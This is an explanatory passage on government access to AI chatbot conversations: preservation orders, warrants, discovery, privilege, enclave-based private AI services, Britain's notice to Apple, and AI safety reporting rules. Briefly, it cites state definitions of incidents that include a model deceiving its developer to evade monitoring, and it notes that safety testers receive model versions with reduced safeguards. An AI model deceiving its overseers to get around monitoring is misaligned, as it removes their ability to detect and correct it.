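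Investigators can keep an account's data from being deleted, without going to a judge, by asking the company to preserve it. OpenAI preserves the data for 90 days and will extend that once by another 90. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received preservation requests covering 29 accounts, but demands for the contents of only eight.

A court can also override a deletion policy for many users at once. In May 2025, a magistrate judge hearing the New York Times' copyright suit against OpenAI ordered the company to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order* reports that the order covered temporary chats and chats that users had deleted. It applied to ordinary free and paying ChatGPT users, but not to business customers whose contracts said OpenAI would store nothing. OpenAI's *How we're responding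 to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) reports that the company's duty to keep new data ended on September 26, 2025, although the Times still wanted it to hold some data from April to September.

A short retention period protects users from a demand that arrives after their conversations are deleted, but a preservation order can suspend deletion. Not storing conversations at all is safer, and some services also process them in a form their operators cannot read.

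### The first known warrant

In October 2025, *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data In First Known Warrant* (Brewster, 2025) reported on a warrant that a federal court in Maine had just unsealed. Homeland Security Investigations agents had been trying to identify the administrator of several dark web sites that hosted child sexual abuse material. The administrator told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT and shared some of the prompts and replies. The agents then obtained a warrant for OpenAI's data on the user who had written those prompts. According to Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts*, the prompts seemed to have no connection to the crimes. Stanford CIS (2025), a law school research center, noted that there may be earlier warrants that are still secret.

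The government had a strong case for this warrant, because it sought one suspect in a serious crime and had reason to think OpenAI could identify the person. The method is more troubling. Investigators usually name an account and ask what it contains, but here they had the text and asked whose it was. Pfefferkorn points out that a company that can find one account this way could probably also list everyone who had typed a given prompt. Lawyers call this kind of demand a reverse warrant, because it begins with no suspect and collects data on many innocent people to find one.

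Such demands can spread quickly. Police began asking Google to identify every device that had been near a crime scene, using what became known as geofence warrants. After Google started complying, these grew to more than a quarter of all the warrants it received in the United States. Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer answer them. This was inability by design for one kind of demand, since Google could still answer ordinary warrants for a named user's account. An AI developer could similarly choose not to build tools that search every user's conversations for a phrase, although its safety staff may want such tools to find misuse.

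### Narrowing or contesting a demand

A demand's wording often shows that it is too broad. It may describe a prompt or topic without identifying an account, set no dates, or ask for everything in an account when the suspected crime took place in one week. OpenAI requires each request to identify the account unambiguously and specify the period and the kinds of records wanted, so its lawyers can reject many such demands without making a constitutional argument. Anthropic says it may reject requests that are too broad or vague, and it encourages agencies to get data directly from the customer where possible.

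A company usually starts by asking the agent to narrow the request. Agents have a reason to agree, since a judge may later exclude evidence obtained under a warrant that was too broad. If that fails, the company can ask a court to cancel or modify the demand. The statute expressly allows this for SCA court orders when the request is unusually large or would burden the company too much, but it does not mention burdens on the user. In an August 2026 brief to the Fourth Circuit, the court that ruled against Lavabit, the ACLU (2026) argued that companies may raise their users' interests as well.

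A company has a harder time fighting a warrant before complying with it. In 2017, New York's highest court held that Facebook could not appeal a judge's refusal to cancel 381 warrants for its users' accounts. The developer should therefore raise every objection with the first judge, which Lavabit failed to do.

### Secrecy orders

OpenAI and Anthropic both promise to tell users about a demand unless the law forbids it, with exceptions for emergencies. The law often does forbid it, because a judge can order a company to keep a subpoena, court order or warrant secret. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Digital Sneak and Peek* reports that such secrecy orders can last indefinitely and that prosecutors routinely justify them with boilerplate. In 2018, the Justice Department subpoenaed Apple for data on two Democratic members of Congress, and secrecy orders kept this hidden until 2021.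 A bipartisan bill, the NDO Fairness Act, would limit the length and scope of these orders.

Some secrecy is justified because a suspect who learns of a warrant may destroy evidence or flee. But the user has the most reason to object, and during a secrecy order only the company can. A developer's lawyers should check that the order has an end date and gives reasons specific to the case. If either is missing, they can ask the judge to change the order. They also need to track when each order expires, because OpenAI promises to notify users after that point.

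### Demands across borders

The CLOUD Act of 2018 settled that a US company must hand over data it controls even if the data is stored abroad. It also lets the United States make agreements that allow foreign police to send demands directly to American companies, and Britain and Australia have such agreements. Police in most other countries must ask the US government for help under a treaty, and a US judge must then approve a warrant for the contents of any conversations. This process can take months.

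Under the EU's data protection rules, by contrast, a foreign court's order does not by itself justify sending personal data abroad. OpenAI serves users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland through an Irish subsidiary, which tells non-Irish agencies to go through the Irish authorities. A US warrant addressed to the American parent could bypass that arrangement. The result would depend on whether the parent controls the data. If its engineers in California can retrieve a German user's chats, an American judge would probably find that it does.

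If a US demand conflicts with foreign law, the company could face penalties in one country for obeying the law of the other. The CLOUD Act provides a special procedure for contesting such demands, but only when the conflict is with the law of a country that has an agreement with the United States under the Act. Otherwise, the company can only make a general request that the judge respect foreign law. A mismatch between the company named in the demand and the company that has the contract with the user is a warning sign, so the legal team should check where the user lives before searching for the data.

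### How often governments ask

Developers' transparency reports show that demands are still rare but growing quickly. The table uses OpenAI's figures for the second halves of 2024 and 2025, the latest totals from its *Trust & transparency* page, and Anthropic's most recent report.

| Company and period | Requests for records | Requests for contents | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57, disclosed data for 43 (75%) | 13, disclosed data for 10 (77%) | 1, disclosed data for 1 |
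| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224, disclosed data for 146 (65%) | 75, disclosed data for 62 (83%) | 10, disclosed data for 1 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20, disclosed data for 7 (35%) | 2, disclosed data for 2 | 0 |

OpenAI's summary for 2026 gives only the number of requests. As of July 2026, Anthropic's newest report covered the second half of 2025. Google has long combined requests for all its services, so its report is a poor guide to how often police ask for Gemini chats.

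OpenAI received 75 requests for content in six months, which is very few for a product that 800 million people were using each week in late 2025. The share it complied with is harder to interpret, because the reports don't distinguish refusals from requests that the agency withdrew or that matched no account. The company is also counted as having disclosed data even if it narrowed a request from five years of chats to one day. The emergency figures are more informative because the company chooses whether to disclose in an emergency, and OpenAI did so in one case out of ten.

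National security demands are even less visible, because US law lets companies report them only in ranges. OpenAI reported between 0 and 249 for the second half of 2025, and Anthropic reported between 0 and 99 for all of 2024, so either company might have received none.

### Demands from private litigants

Courts have ordered the disclosure of far more conversations in private lawsuits than governments have obtained through the demands companies can count. This is surprising because the SCA has no exception that lets a private party subpoena contents from a provider. *From Prompt to Production* (Colorado Lawyer) explains this limit, under which someone suing a ChatGPT user would normally have to ask the user for the chats. OpenAI has separate rules for private parties' requests and produces only what the law permits (OpenAI, 2026). *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (The Law Reporters,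 June 2026) reported that a New York state judge had quashed one such subpoena because the chats were the user's own legal research for a lawsuit.

The developer's position is much weaker when it is the defendant. In the Times case, newspapers and authors wanted to see how ChatGPT used their work. OpenAI, which keeps tens of billions of chat logs, first offered a sample of 20 million with identifying details removed. It then proposed to hand over only the chats in that sample that matched searches for the plaintiffs' works. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected the narrower proposal on November 7, 2025, because other conversations could bear on whether OpenAI's use of the works was fair use. OpenAI published its objections in *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025). Wang refused to reconsider in December, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on January 5, 2026.

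Stein thought that users had a weaker privacy interest in conversations they had voluntarily given to OpenAI than people have in secretly recorded phone calls. According to Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery*, he relied on the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details, and a court order limiting who could see the logs. These safeguards help, but people describe their lives in these chats, so removing names will not make every chat anonymous. In March 2026, *OpenAI Must Produce Chat Logs, Exec Diary In Copyright MDL* (Schliep, 2026) reported another order in the litigation, for tens of millions of logs.

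Other plaintiffs have sought the chats of a single person. In April 2026, a California state judge gave OpenAI until April 17 to hand a man's logs to lawyers for his former girlfriend, who said he was a danger to her, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. One of the plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge case is a government, and a government that sues a developer can seek conversations through discovery, without the probable cause a warrant requires.

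### Whether chats with an AI are privileged

*United States of America v. Bradley Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026), a criminal case, is the leading ruling on privilege. A federal judge in New York considered about 31 documents recording an executive's exchanges with Anthropic's Claude. Prosecutors had accused the executive, Bradley Heppner, of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning that he was a target, Heppner used Claude to work out defense strategies. He later shared the results with his lawyers and argued that this protected the documents from prosecutors.

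Judge Jed Rakoff ruled against Heppner on February 10 and explained why a week later. Claude is not a lawyer, so the chats were not communications between a lawyer and a client. They were not confidential either, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on users' conversations and disclose them to third parties, including government regulators. Rakoff also rejected a separate claim that the documents were protected as trial preparation, because Heppner had acted without his lawyers' direction. Rakoff suggested that the answer might be different if a lawyer had told Heppner to use Claude.

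The first reason was enough to decide the attorney-client privilege question. The second could have wider effects, because Rakoff supported a ruling for prosecutors by quoting Stein's opinion in the Times case, which concerned newspapers' demands. If courts keep reading privacy policies this way, the government may cite those policies to argue that users have no Fourth Amendment protection either. That argument would be mistaken, because Warshak held that a person can reasonably expect police to get a warrant for messages that a company's staff can read. A developer can help its users by promising in its terms not to disclose conversations without a warrant.

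Other courts have given AI users more protection. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) contrasts Heppner with a civil case in Michigan, where a federal court protected a self-represented litigant's use of ChatGPT. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants a new legal privilege for conversations with AI, but no US court has recognized one.

The prosecutors did not need Anthropic's help to get Heppner's chats, because FBI agents had found the documents when they searched his home. Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026) relays a Washington Post review that found chatbot logs cited in 12 court cases over two years. It also relays a defense lawyer's observation that most people agree when police ask to look through their phones. A developer's safeguards on its own servers do not protect the copies that users keep.

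## Building an AI service whose operator cannot read the conversations

Messaging companies use end-to-end encryption, in which only the devices at the two ends hold the keys, so the company carries data it cannot read. With a chatbot, one of those ends is the company's own computer. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a technical account of the cloud service behind the iPhone's AI features, explains that data center hardware needs unencrypted access to a request to answer it, which rules out end-to-end encryption in the usual sense.

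An operator that wants to be unable to read conversations can run the model on the user's device, delete each conversation immediately, process it inside sealed hardware, or compute on it while it stays encrypted.

### Running the model on the user's device

If the model runs on a phone or laptop, the developer never receives the conversation, so a warrant served on the developer yields no conversations. The user controls the machine, researchers can inspect it, and there is no central store to raid. This option is the closest to the locked iPhone and has the same weakness, because police can seize the device.

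Phones and laptops can only run fairly small models, so Apple, which has long preferred to process data on the device, still sends harder requests to data centers. A determined user could also copy a model's weights from the device, so developers that keep their weights private, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, could hardly ship their best models on users' devices.

### Deleting conversations at once

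A developer can instead keep the model in its data center and delete each conversation after sending the reply. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer this to some business customers, usually under the name zero data retention. It needs no special hardware and leaves no conversations for the government to obtain with a later warrant.

But the customer has to take the company's word for it. Apple's engineers describe how a company can break such a promise by accident. A software update may add unintended logging, or a machine that distributes traffic may record thousands of requests while staff investigate a fault. Outsiders have no general way to detect either. An operator that deletes everything today could also obey an order to start recording one account tomorrow, so deletion protects only past conversations.

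### Sealed hardware and remote attestation

Secure enclave computing, also called confidential computing, processes data in a part of a computer that the rest of the machine cannot look into. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and blocks access from outside, even by the administrator who runs the machine. (Apple's Secure Enclave, the security processor in newer iPhones, is a narrower thing that mainly guards keys.)

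Remote attestation lets a user's device check which software is running inside an enclave. Users need this check because a sealed enclave could also run a program that copied every prompt to the police. The hardware computes a digest of the software, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program, and signs it with a key that outsiders can trace to genuine hardware. The user's device checks the signature and compares the digest with the one it expects. The signed report also covers the enclave's public encryption key, so the device can encrypt a message that only that enclave can decrypt.

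This lets a developer run large models in a data center without sending the weights to customers, but the user has to trust the chip's maker and whoever decides which software is acceptable.

### Computing on encrypted data

Two mathematical techniques would remove most of the need for that trust. With fully homomorphic encryption, a server calculates on encrypted numbers and produces an encrypted result that only the user can open. With multi-party computation, several companies each process a scrambled share of the data, and nobody can reconstruct the text unless enough of them collude. To get the text, a government would have to compel several companies, perhaps in several countries.

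Both techniques are far too slow to replace enclaves, according to *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), the security firm NCC Group's review of a Google service. Homomorphic encryption is many orders of magnitude less efficient than AI requires. The two techniques can handle simple tasks such as producing a digital signature, but answering a prompt takes millions to billions of times more computation. Anderson and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, some machine must process the plain text, and users must trust the company that built it.

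### One request through an enclave service

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which Apple announced in 2024, shows how the pieces fit together. A request goes through these steps:

1. The iPhone determines that a task needs a larger model and assembles the prompt, the choice of model and some settings.
2. It contacts the service through a relay that another company operates, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple. It also presents a single-use token proving that the request is legitimate. Apple's server signed the token without seeing it, a method called a blind signature, so Apple cannot link the token to a person.
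3. A load balancer, which cannot read the prompt, returns a list of machines that are probably free. Because it does not know who is asking, it cannot steer a chosen user to a chosen machine.
4. The phone checks each machine's certificate and attestation. It accepts a machine only if the digest of its software matches a release in a public log.
5. The phone encrypts the request so that only the machines that passed can open it.
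6. One of them decrypts the request, and the model reads it and writes a reply, which goes back to the phone.
7. The machine deletes the data. It has no remote login and no general-purpose logging, and every restart discards the keys to its storage, so anything left there by mistake becomes unreadable.

The model still processes the prompt in plain text in step 6. Apple claims that no person can read it there and that nothing remains afterward.

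### How the deployed services differ

Google announced a similar service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. It also sends requests through outside relays and discards data when the session ends. The main difference is that an iPhone itself checks each server's software against a public log, while Google's phones check that the server can use a particular secret key, and Google's internal systems decide which servers may use that key. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) reports that the company published digests of its server programs but had not yet let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence.

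WhatsApp, which Meta owns, announced Private Processing in April 2025 so that users could ask for AI summaries of messages that are otherwise end-to-end encrypted. Private Processing runs on enclaves from AMD and NVIDIA, and the app checks the service's software against a log that another company keeps. NCC Group published a review of the summary service the same year. Confer, a chatbot from Signal creator Moxie Marlinspike, applies the same method to a whole assistant. It encrypts saved chats with keys that stay with the user, so an operator can offer a chat history without being able to read it.

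| Service | Where the model runs | What outsiders can check | Whom the user must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Apple's servers, and since 2026 some Google Cloud machines | A public log that the phone consults, and the software itself | Apple, which writes the phone's software |
| Google Private AI Compute | Google's own AI chips | Published digests and an outside review | Google as a company |
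| WhatsApp Private Processing | Servers with AMD and NVIDIA enclaves | A log kept by another company, and outside reviews | Meta for the app, and the chipmakers |
| Confer | Servers with enclaves | Published code and a public log | Confer for the app, and the chipmakers |

Misuse is harder to detect when a service's operator cannot read the conversations. Google runs an automated safety filter inside its sealed system, but its staff cannot review a suspicious conversation or connect it with others.

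OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to read conversations with their main chatbots, so both can still supply them when they receive a warrant. During its dispute with the New York Times, OpenAI said its long-term plans included encrypting ChatGPT messages on the user's device so that even OpenAI could not read them, but it gave no date. In 2025, Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs published research on running models inside enclaves to protect both model weights and users' data. For businesses that want more privacy, the two companies mostly offer zero retention, which limits what they keep but leaves them able to read it.

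### Whether a court could order altered software

An operator that runs its service in enclaves and stores no conversations cannot hand over past ones. A government could still ask it to change the software to record future conversations, much as the FBI asked Apple to change iOS in 2016.

If a court ordered Apple to record a suspect's requests to Private Cloud Compute, Apple could write server software that copied prompts. But iPhones would not send requests to servers running that software until Apple entered the software's digest in the public log, where nobody can remove an entry without detection. Apple promises to publish the software behind each entry within 90 days, or sooner if a relevant update is available. Until then, outsiders might see only that a new version existed, as they do after any routine update. Researchers would then have to find the alteration in the compiled program.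 They probably would, because many people would like to catch Apple doing this, but by then the suspect might have stopped using the service or the police might already have what they wanted.

Apple also could not easily target one person with the altered software. The load balancer routes requests without identifying the user, so the software would have to run on many machines and process other people's prompts, perhaps searching them for the suspect's name. Apple would therefore have a stronger burden argument than it had over Farook's phone, since the order would expose many people who were not under investigation. The argument might still fail, since the trial judge in the Lavabit case accepted a similar risk on the expectation that agents would not abuse their access.

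Apple could also defeat the system by changing the phone's software. It writes and signs the code that performs the check in step 4, and a version of iOS that skipped the check, or copied the prompt before encrypting it, would leave no trace in the server log. A signed file limited to one phone, like the one the government proposed in 2016, could target one user of an AI service, although Apple would have to get the file onto a phone that the suspect was still using. Apple would therefore be in roughly the same position as in 2016, when it was able to do the work but could argue that no court may order it to.

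Google would find it easier to comply. Anderson and colleagues explain that Google could make Borg Prime, the system that assigns work to its servers, issue a fraudulent authorization to a modified server, which would then send users' data elsewhere. They rate the protection against rogue employees highly but say that data remains exposed if Google, "as a whole organization," decides to expose it. Google says that the data is not available to anyone but the user, "including Google." That fairly describes what its staff can ordinarily do, but a court order binds the whole organization, and the design cannot stop the whole organization from exposing the data.

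In the United States, capturing prompts as they arrive would probably require a wiretap order, which is harder to obtain than a search warrant. Federal law requires companies to help with wiretaps, but with minimal interference to their service. In *Company v. United States* (2003), the Ninth Circuit used that limit to reject an order that would have turned a car's emergency-call system into a listening device, because the eavesdropping disabled the system for the customer. An AI company could argue that secretly making a sealed service readable destroys the privacy the customer signed up for. The government would answer that the chatbot would keep working normally, which would weaken the comparison with the car.

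### Weaknesses in the hardware

A government might not need the operator's cooperation if it could break the enclave. Researchers have published many attacks on enclaves. Some infer secrets from the timing or pattern of a processor's activity, and chipmakers have fixed a number of these. In 2025, several academic teams showed that a person with physical access to a server could use inexpensive equipment to observe or tamper with the traffic between its processor and memory. Some teams recovered the keys that sign attestation reports, which would let an attacker pass off an unprotected machine as a sealed one. Chipmakers generally consider such physical attacks outside what enclaves are meant to prevent.

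Even if a service is designed so that its operator cannot read conversations, the operator or the cloud company it rents from has physical access to the machines. A company that says it cannot read conversations may therefore mean that it cannot do so without attacking its own equipment. No US court has considered whether it could order a company to carry out such an attack, and the company would have a strong argument that the order imposed an unreasonable burden.

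To guard against physical attacks, Apple photographs server components at high resolution before sealing them in, and an outside observer monitors the checks when the servers reach the data center. Only a few machines can read each request, so an attacker who compromised one would see only a small share of traffic and could not target a particular person. Apple also had the accounting firm Ernst & Young examine its controls over server setup for the year to April 2026 (Apple, 2026).

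In 2026, Apple began running some of its AI features on Google Cloud, with chips from NVIDIA and Intel. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that it does not rely on the chips' enclave features alone, and that the parts most useful for stealing data must pass attestation by at least two independent vendors. Google has the machines, while Apple decides which software iPhones trust. This split would make it harder for a government to get conversations through either company alone, an advantage that Google's own service lacks.

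### Britain's secret order to Apple

A government can also outlaw the design. Under Britain's *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, the home secretary, the minister for policing and domestic security, can give a communications company a technical capability notice. The notice obliges the company to remain able to assist with warrants, and it can require the company to remove encryption that it applied itself. The minister must first consult the company and consider the cost, the technical feasibility and the number of users. A Judicial Commissioner, who reviews surveillance decisions, must approve the notice. The company must then comply, even if it is based abroad, and needs permission to reveal that the notice exists.

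Keenan and Basri (2026), in *The Ticker Tape*, point out that a notice does not authorize surveillance, since police or intelligence agencies still need a warrant. But it removes the protection that US contempt law gives a company that cannot comply. In Britain, the minister weighs feasibility as one factor, and a company's inability to comply is the problem a notice is meant to fix.

A company can ask the government to review a notice and can then appeal to a tribunal. Under a 2024 amendment, it must not make changes during the review that would reduce the access it can provide. The government's *Policy statement on draft regulations for the notification of proposed changes*, from the same year, describes a further power to make some companies report planned technical changes that could affect lawful access. If Apple had been under such a duty in 2014, it would have had to tell the British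 government about iOS 8 before releasing it.

Apple normally holds the keys to most of what customers store in iCloud, including backups, which is why it could give the FBI Farook's backups. Customers who turn on Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting, keep those keys only on their own devices. On February 7, 2025, the Washington Post reported that Britain had ordered Apple to ensure it could provide access to data protected this way, for users anywhere in the world.

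Apple stopped offering the setting to new British users on February 21, according to TechRadar's *We will never build a backdoor* (2025). Apple said the change affected ten kinds of data, including backups, photos and notes. Passwords, health data, iMessage and FaceTime remained end-to-end encrypted. Apple said it had never built a backdoor or master key and never would. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) suggests that Apple effectively complied by withdrawing the feature, although the text of the order remains secret.

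Apple could not turn the setting off for people who already used it because it did not have their keys. It said they would have to turn it off themselves to keep their accounts, but *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) reports that it had not announced a deadline as of November 19, 2026. By then, those users had kept their protection for 21 months after Apple withdrew the feature from everyone else in the UK, which shows that a company can put data out of its own reach, even when it is under legal pressure to undo the design.

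### The fight over secrecy

Apple challenged the order in early 2025 at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The government asked to keep even the existence of the case secret, but the tribunal refused in April. Privacy International, Liberty and two individuals brought their own challenge. The tribunal rejected WhatsApp's request to join the proceedings, according to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*.

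The United States objected too, because the order reportedly covered Americans. In August 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop it. Weeks later the British government issued a second order, limited to British users, according to the Financial Times, as cited in Computer Weekly's *Home Office issues new 'backdoor' order over Apple encryption*. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple filed another in July 2026.

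The government's policy was to neither confirm nor deny that any order existed, and it argued that confirmation would harm national security. On November 19, 2026, in *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) rejected that argument and confirmed that the home secretary had given Apple a notice. Newspapers had cited government sources, and the judges inferred that the government had authorized those briefings, so hostile actors would learn little from official confirmation. According to the Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026), the government's witness said, without giving details, that an investigation had found no official source for the reports. The government also had not shown that the tribunal's disclosures in April 2025 had caused any damage.

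This was the first time a British court or tribunal had publicly confirmed such a notice against the government's wishes, according to Keenan and Basri. The judges agreed with the government that publishing the notice's full contents would harm national security, but did not decide whether the notice was lawful. Both sides expect a hearing on that question in the first half of 2027. Apple will argue that the act does not let the government regulate the privacy features a company offers, and that the notice interferes with human rights more than its aim justifies.

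The British government has a serious case. Its spokesperson said that a judge can authorize a search of a criminal's home, parcel or car, that online data should be no different, and that elected governments and independent judges should decide such matters, not company boardrooms. Orenstein refused the Brooklyn request mainly because Congress had not granted the power. That reason has less force in Britain, where Parliament legislated in 2016. But Parliament legislated in general terms, and until this ruling the public had no official confirmation that the government had used the power against a feature available to millions of people.

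Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* argues that any deliberate access point will attract hackers and encourage other governments to demand the same. This is persuasive if Apple would have to build a new way into encrypted accounts. It is less persuasive if Apple can comply by returning British users to the default setting, under which it holds the keys, as most cloud companies do. Those users would lose a stronger protection, but Apple already operates that access point for most of its customers.

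Britain's Investigatory Powers Act probably covers AI chatbots, because it defines telecommunications operators broadly, but no tribunal has ruled on this. If it does, the home secretary could issue a notice requiring a company to be able to supply conversations from an enclave service. The company could then weaken the service, withdraw it from Britain or challenge the notice. Even if the company were forbidden to mention the notice, anyone could see in a public log that the server software had changed, unless the government also required a change to the app.

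### European plans for access to encrypted data

The European Union has not adopted a power like Britain's. In June 2025, the European Commission published a roadmap for lawful police access to data, which did not itself require companies to weaken their encryption. The Commission promised a technology roadmap on encryption in 2026 and better tools for Europol, the EU's police agency, to decrypt data from 2030. A separate proposal from 2022 would have let authorities order services to scan private messages, including encrypted ones, for child sexual abuse material. In November 2025, EU governments agreed on a negotiating position that left out compulsory scanning.

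The European Convention on Human Rights, which binds Britain and every EU country, may limit any future requirement. In 2024, the European Court of Human Rights found that Russian measures, including an order for the messaging service Telegram to decrypt users' communications, impaired the very essence of the right to privacy. Campaigners cite the ruling, their strongest European authority, against the British notice. Britain can reply that Russian law gave the security services direct access to communications with few safeguards, whereas a British notice needs a Judicial Commissioner's approval and each use of it needs separate legal authority.

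## Deciding which safety records a government may see

Apple held nothing in 2016 that resembled an AI developer's safety records. The FBI wanted the data on Farook's phone, and nobody asked Apple for its research into the iPhone's dangers. Safety records describe the developer's product and conduct, so a regulator can have a good reason to see them even if no customer has committed a crime.

A company can run a service without being able to read its customers' messages, but a developer needs its own test results to manage a dangerous model, so inability by design does not suit safety records. The developer therefore has to decide who sees which records, in how much detail and how soon. The law leaves it less choice about evaluation results and incident reports than about flagged users and newly discovered vulnerabilities.

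### Evaluation results

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law covers developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Under section 22757.12, these large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, along with the results, when they release a new model. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escapes its developer's control, or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision.

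A developer may black out parts of these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must keep the full version for five years. For models it uses internally, it sends a summary of its risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. SB 53 gives the office no power to demand the test results behind these summaries.

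New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires almost the same documents. But DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York's Department of Financial Services can write further rules as needed, a broad power that California's office lacks. New York could therefore ask for more detail without a new statute.

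The European Union already asks for much more. Its AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, and most of these companies follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Under Measure 7.7 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer gives the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time it goes on sale, and may redact it only where national security law requires. The report includes all evaluation results that bear on serious risks, and at least five random examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The AI Office could therefore hold transcripts of a model answering questions about biological weapons.

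Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they must comply with the AI Act either way. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, note that Meta declined to sign and must show by other means that it complies. According to the Commission's guidelines, companies that don't sign should expect more requests for information.

Under Article 91 of the act, the European Commission can demand a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these requests with fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). The Commission says it prefers to start with informal technical discussions and use these powers as a fallback.

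The US government has no equivalent standing rule. In January 2024, the Commerce Department began using the Defense Production Act to require developers to report safety test results, as LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* describes. President Trump revoked the executive order behind that requirement a year later.

### Incident reports

The deadlines for reporting incidents vary widely.

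| Rule | In force in December 2026? | What a developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, section 22757.13 | Yes | Critical safety incidents, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| New York RAISE Act, section 1422 | No, starts January 1, 2027 | Critical safety incidents, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after the developer concludes, or has good reason to believe, that one occurred |
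| EU AI Act, Article 55(1)(c) | Yes | Serious incidents, to the AI Office and sometimes national authorities | Without undue delay |
| EU code of practice, Measure 9.3 | Yes, for companies that signed | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after learning of the model's involvement |
| | | Serious cybersecurity breaches, including stolen weights | 5 days |
| | | A death | 10 days |
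| | | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Both states also require a developer to warn an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California can seek up to $1 million for each violation. According to IRMI, an insurance publisher, New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

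The states define a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk and a loss of control that kills or injures someone. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The theft of a model's weights counts only if someone dies or is injured as a result. If a foreign intelligence service copied a company's best model and nobody was hurt, California law would not require a report, but the EU code would require one within five days. California's definition seems too narrow here, because a government can do more about stolen weights before anyone misuses them.

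Article 73 of the EU's AI Act sets a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring. The law firm Freshfields says the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 does not cover the reporting duty on makers of the most capable models. The EU has also postponed its rules for high-risk systems until December 2027, and until August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

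The state laws could lose force sooner. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. An executive order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that burden the industry, and DWT's lawyers consider the California and New York laws prime targets.

### Testing a model before release

Governments also test models themselves. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, access to major new models before and after release. The department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests the companies' models. The chairs who drafted the EU code's safety chapter observed that the British institute has no regulation to enforce.

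The institutes have generally worked with a running model without receiving its weights. Companies have given them special versions, including some with fewer safeguards, so testers can see what the model would do for someone who got past its refusals. The EU code describes how much access a developer should give its own evaluators and the independent ones it hires. Kodama and Chen explain that, where security allows, this can include the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and a version with few safeguards. The code recommends at least 20 business days of access before release.

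Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a model itself if a developer's documents are insufficient or if it is investigating a serious risk. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks the powers of the Commission's AI Office among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over leading AI models. The Commission can request access through an API, which lets programs send requests to a model, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code." Article 92 does not mention weights. The Commission could argue that "technical means" includes them, but a developer could reply that legislators would have listed weights alongside source code if they had meant to include them, and that officials can run their tests on the developer's machines.

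When a government agency tests a model through an API, the developer can see the questions, and the agency may not want to reveal classified questions about nuclear weapons. If the agency had the weights, it could test in private, but it would also have a second copy to protect from thieves and could use the model for other purposes. The developer could instead install the model on isolated machines in a government building and keep its own staff in charge of them.

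In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October article in Lawfare called the result a de facto licensing system. A developer that can lose the right to sell its model has limited freedom to refuse a test. In early November, The Information reported that the administration would not release information about the framework, so outsiders cannot tell whether developers ever have to hand over weights under it.

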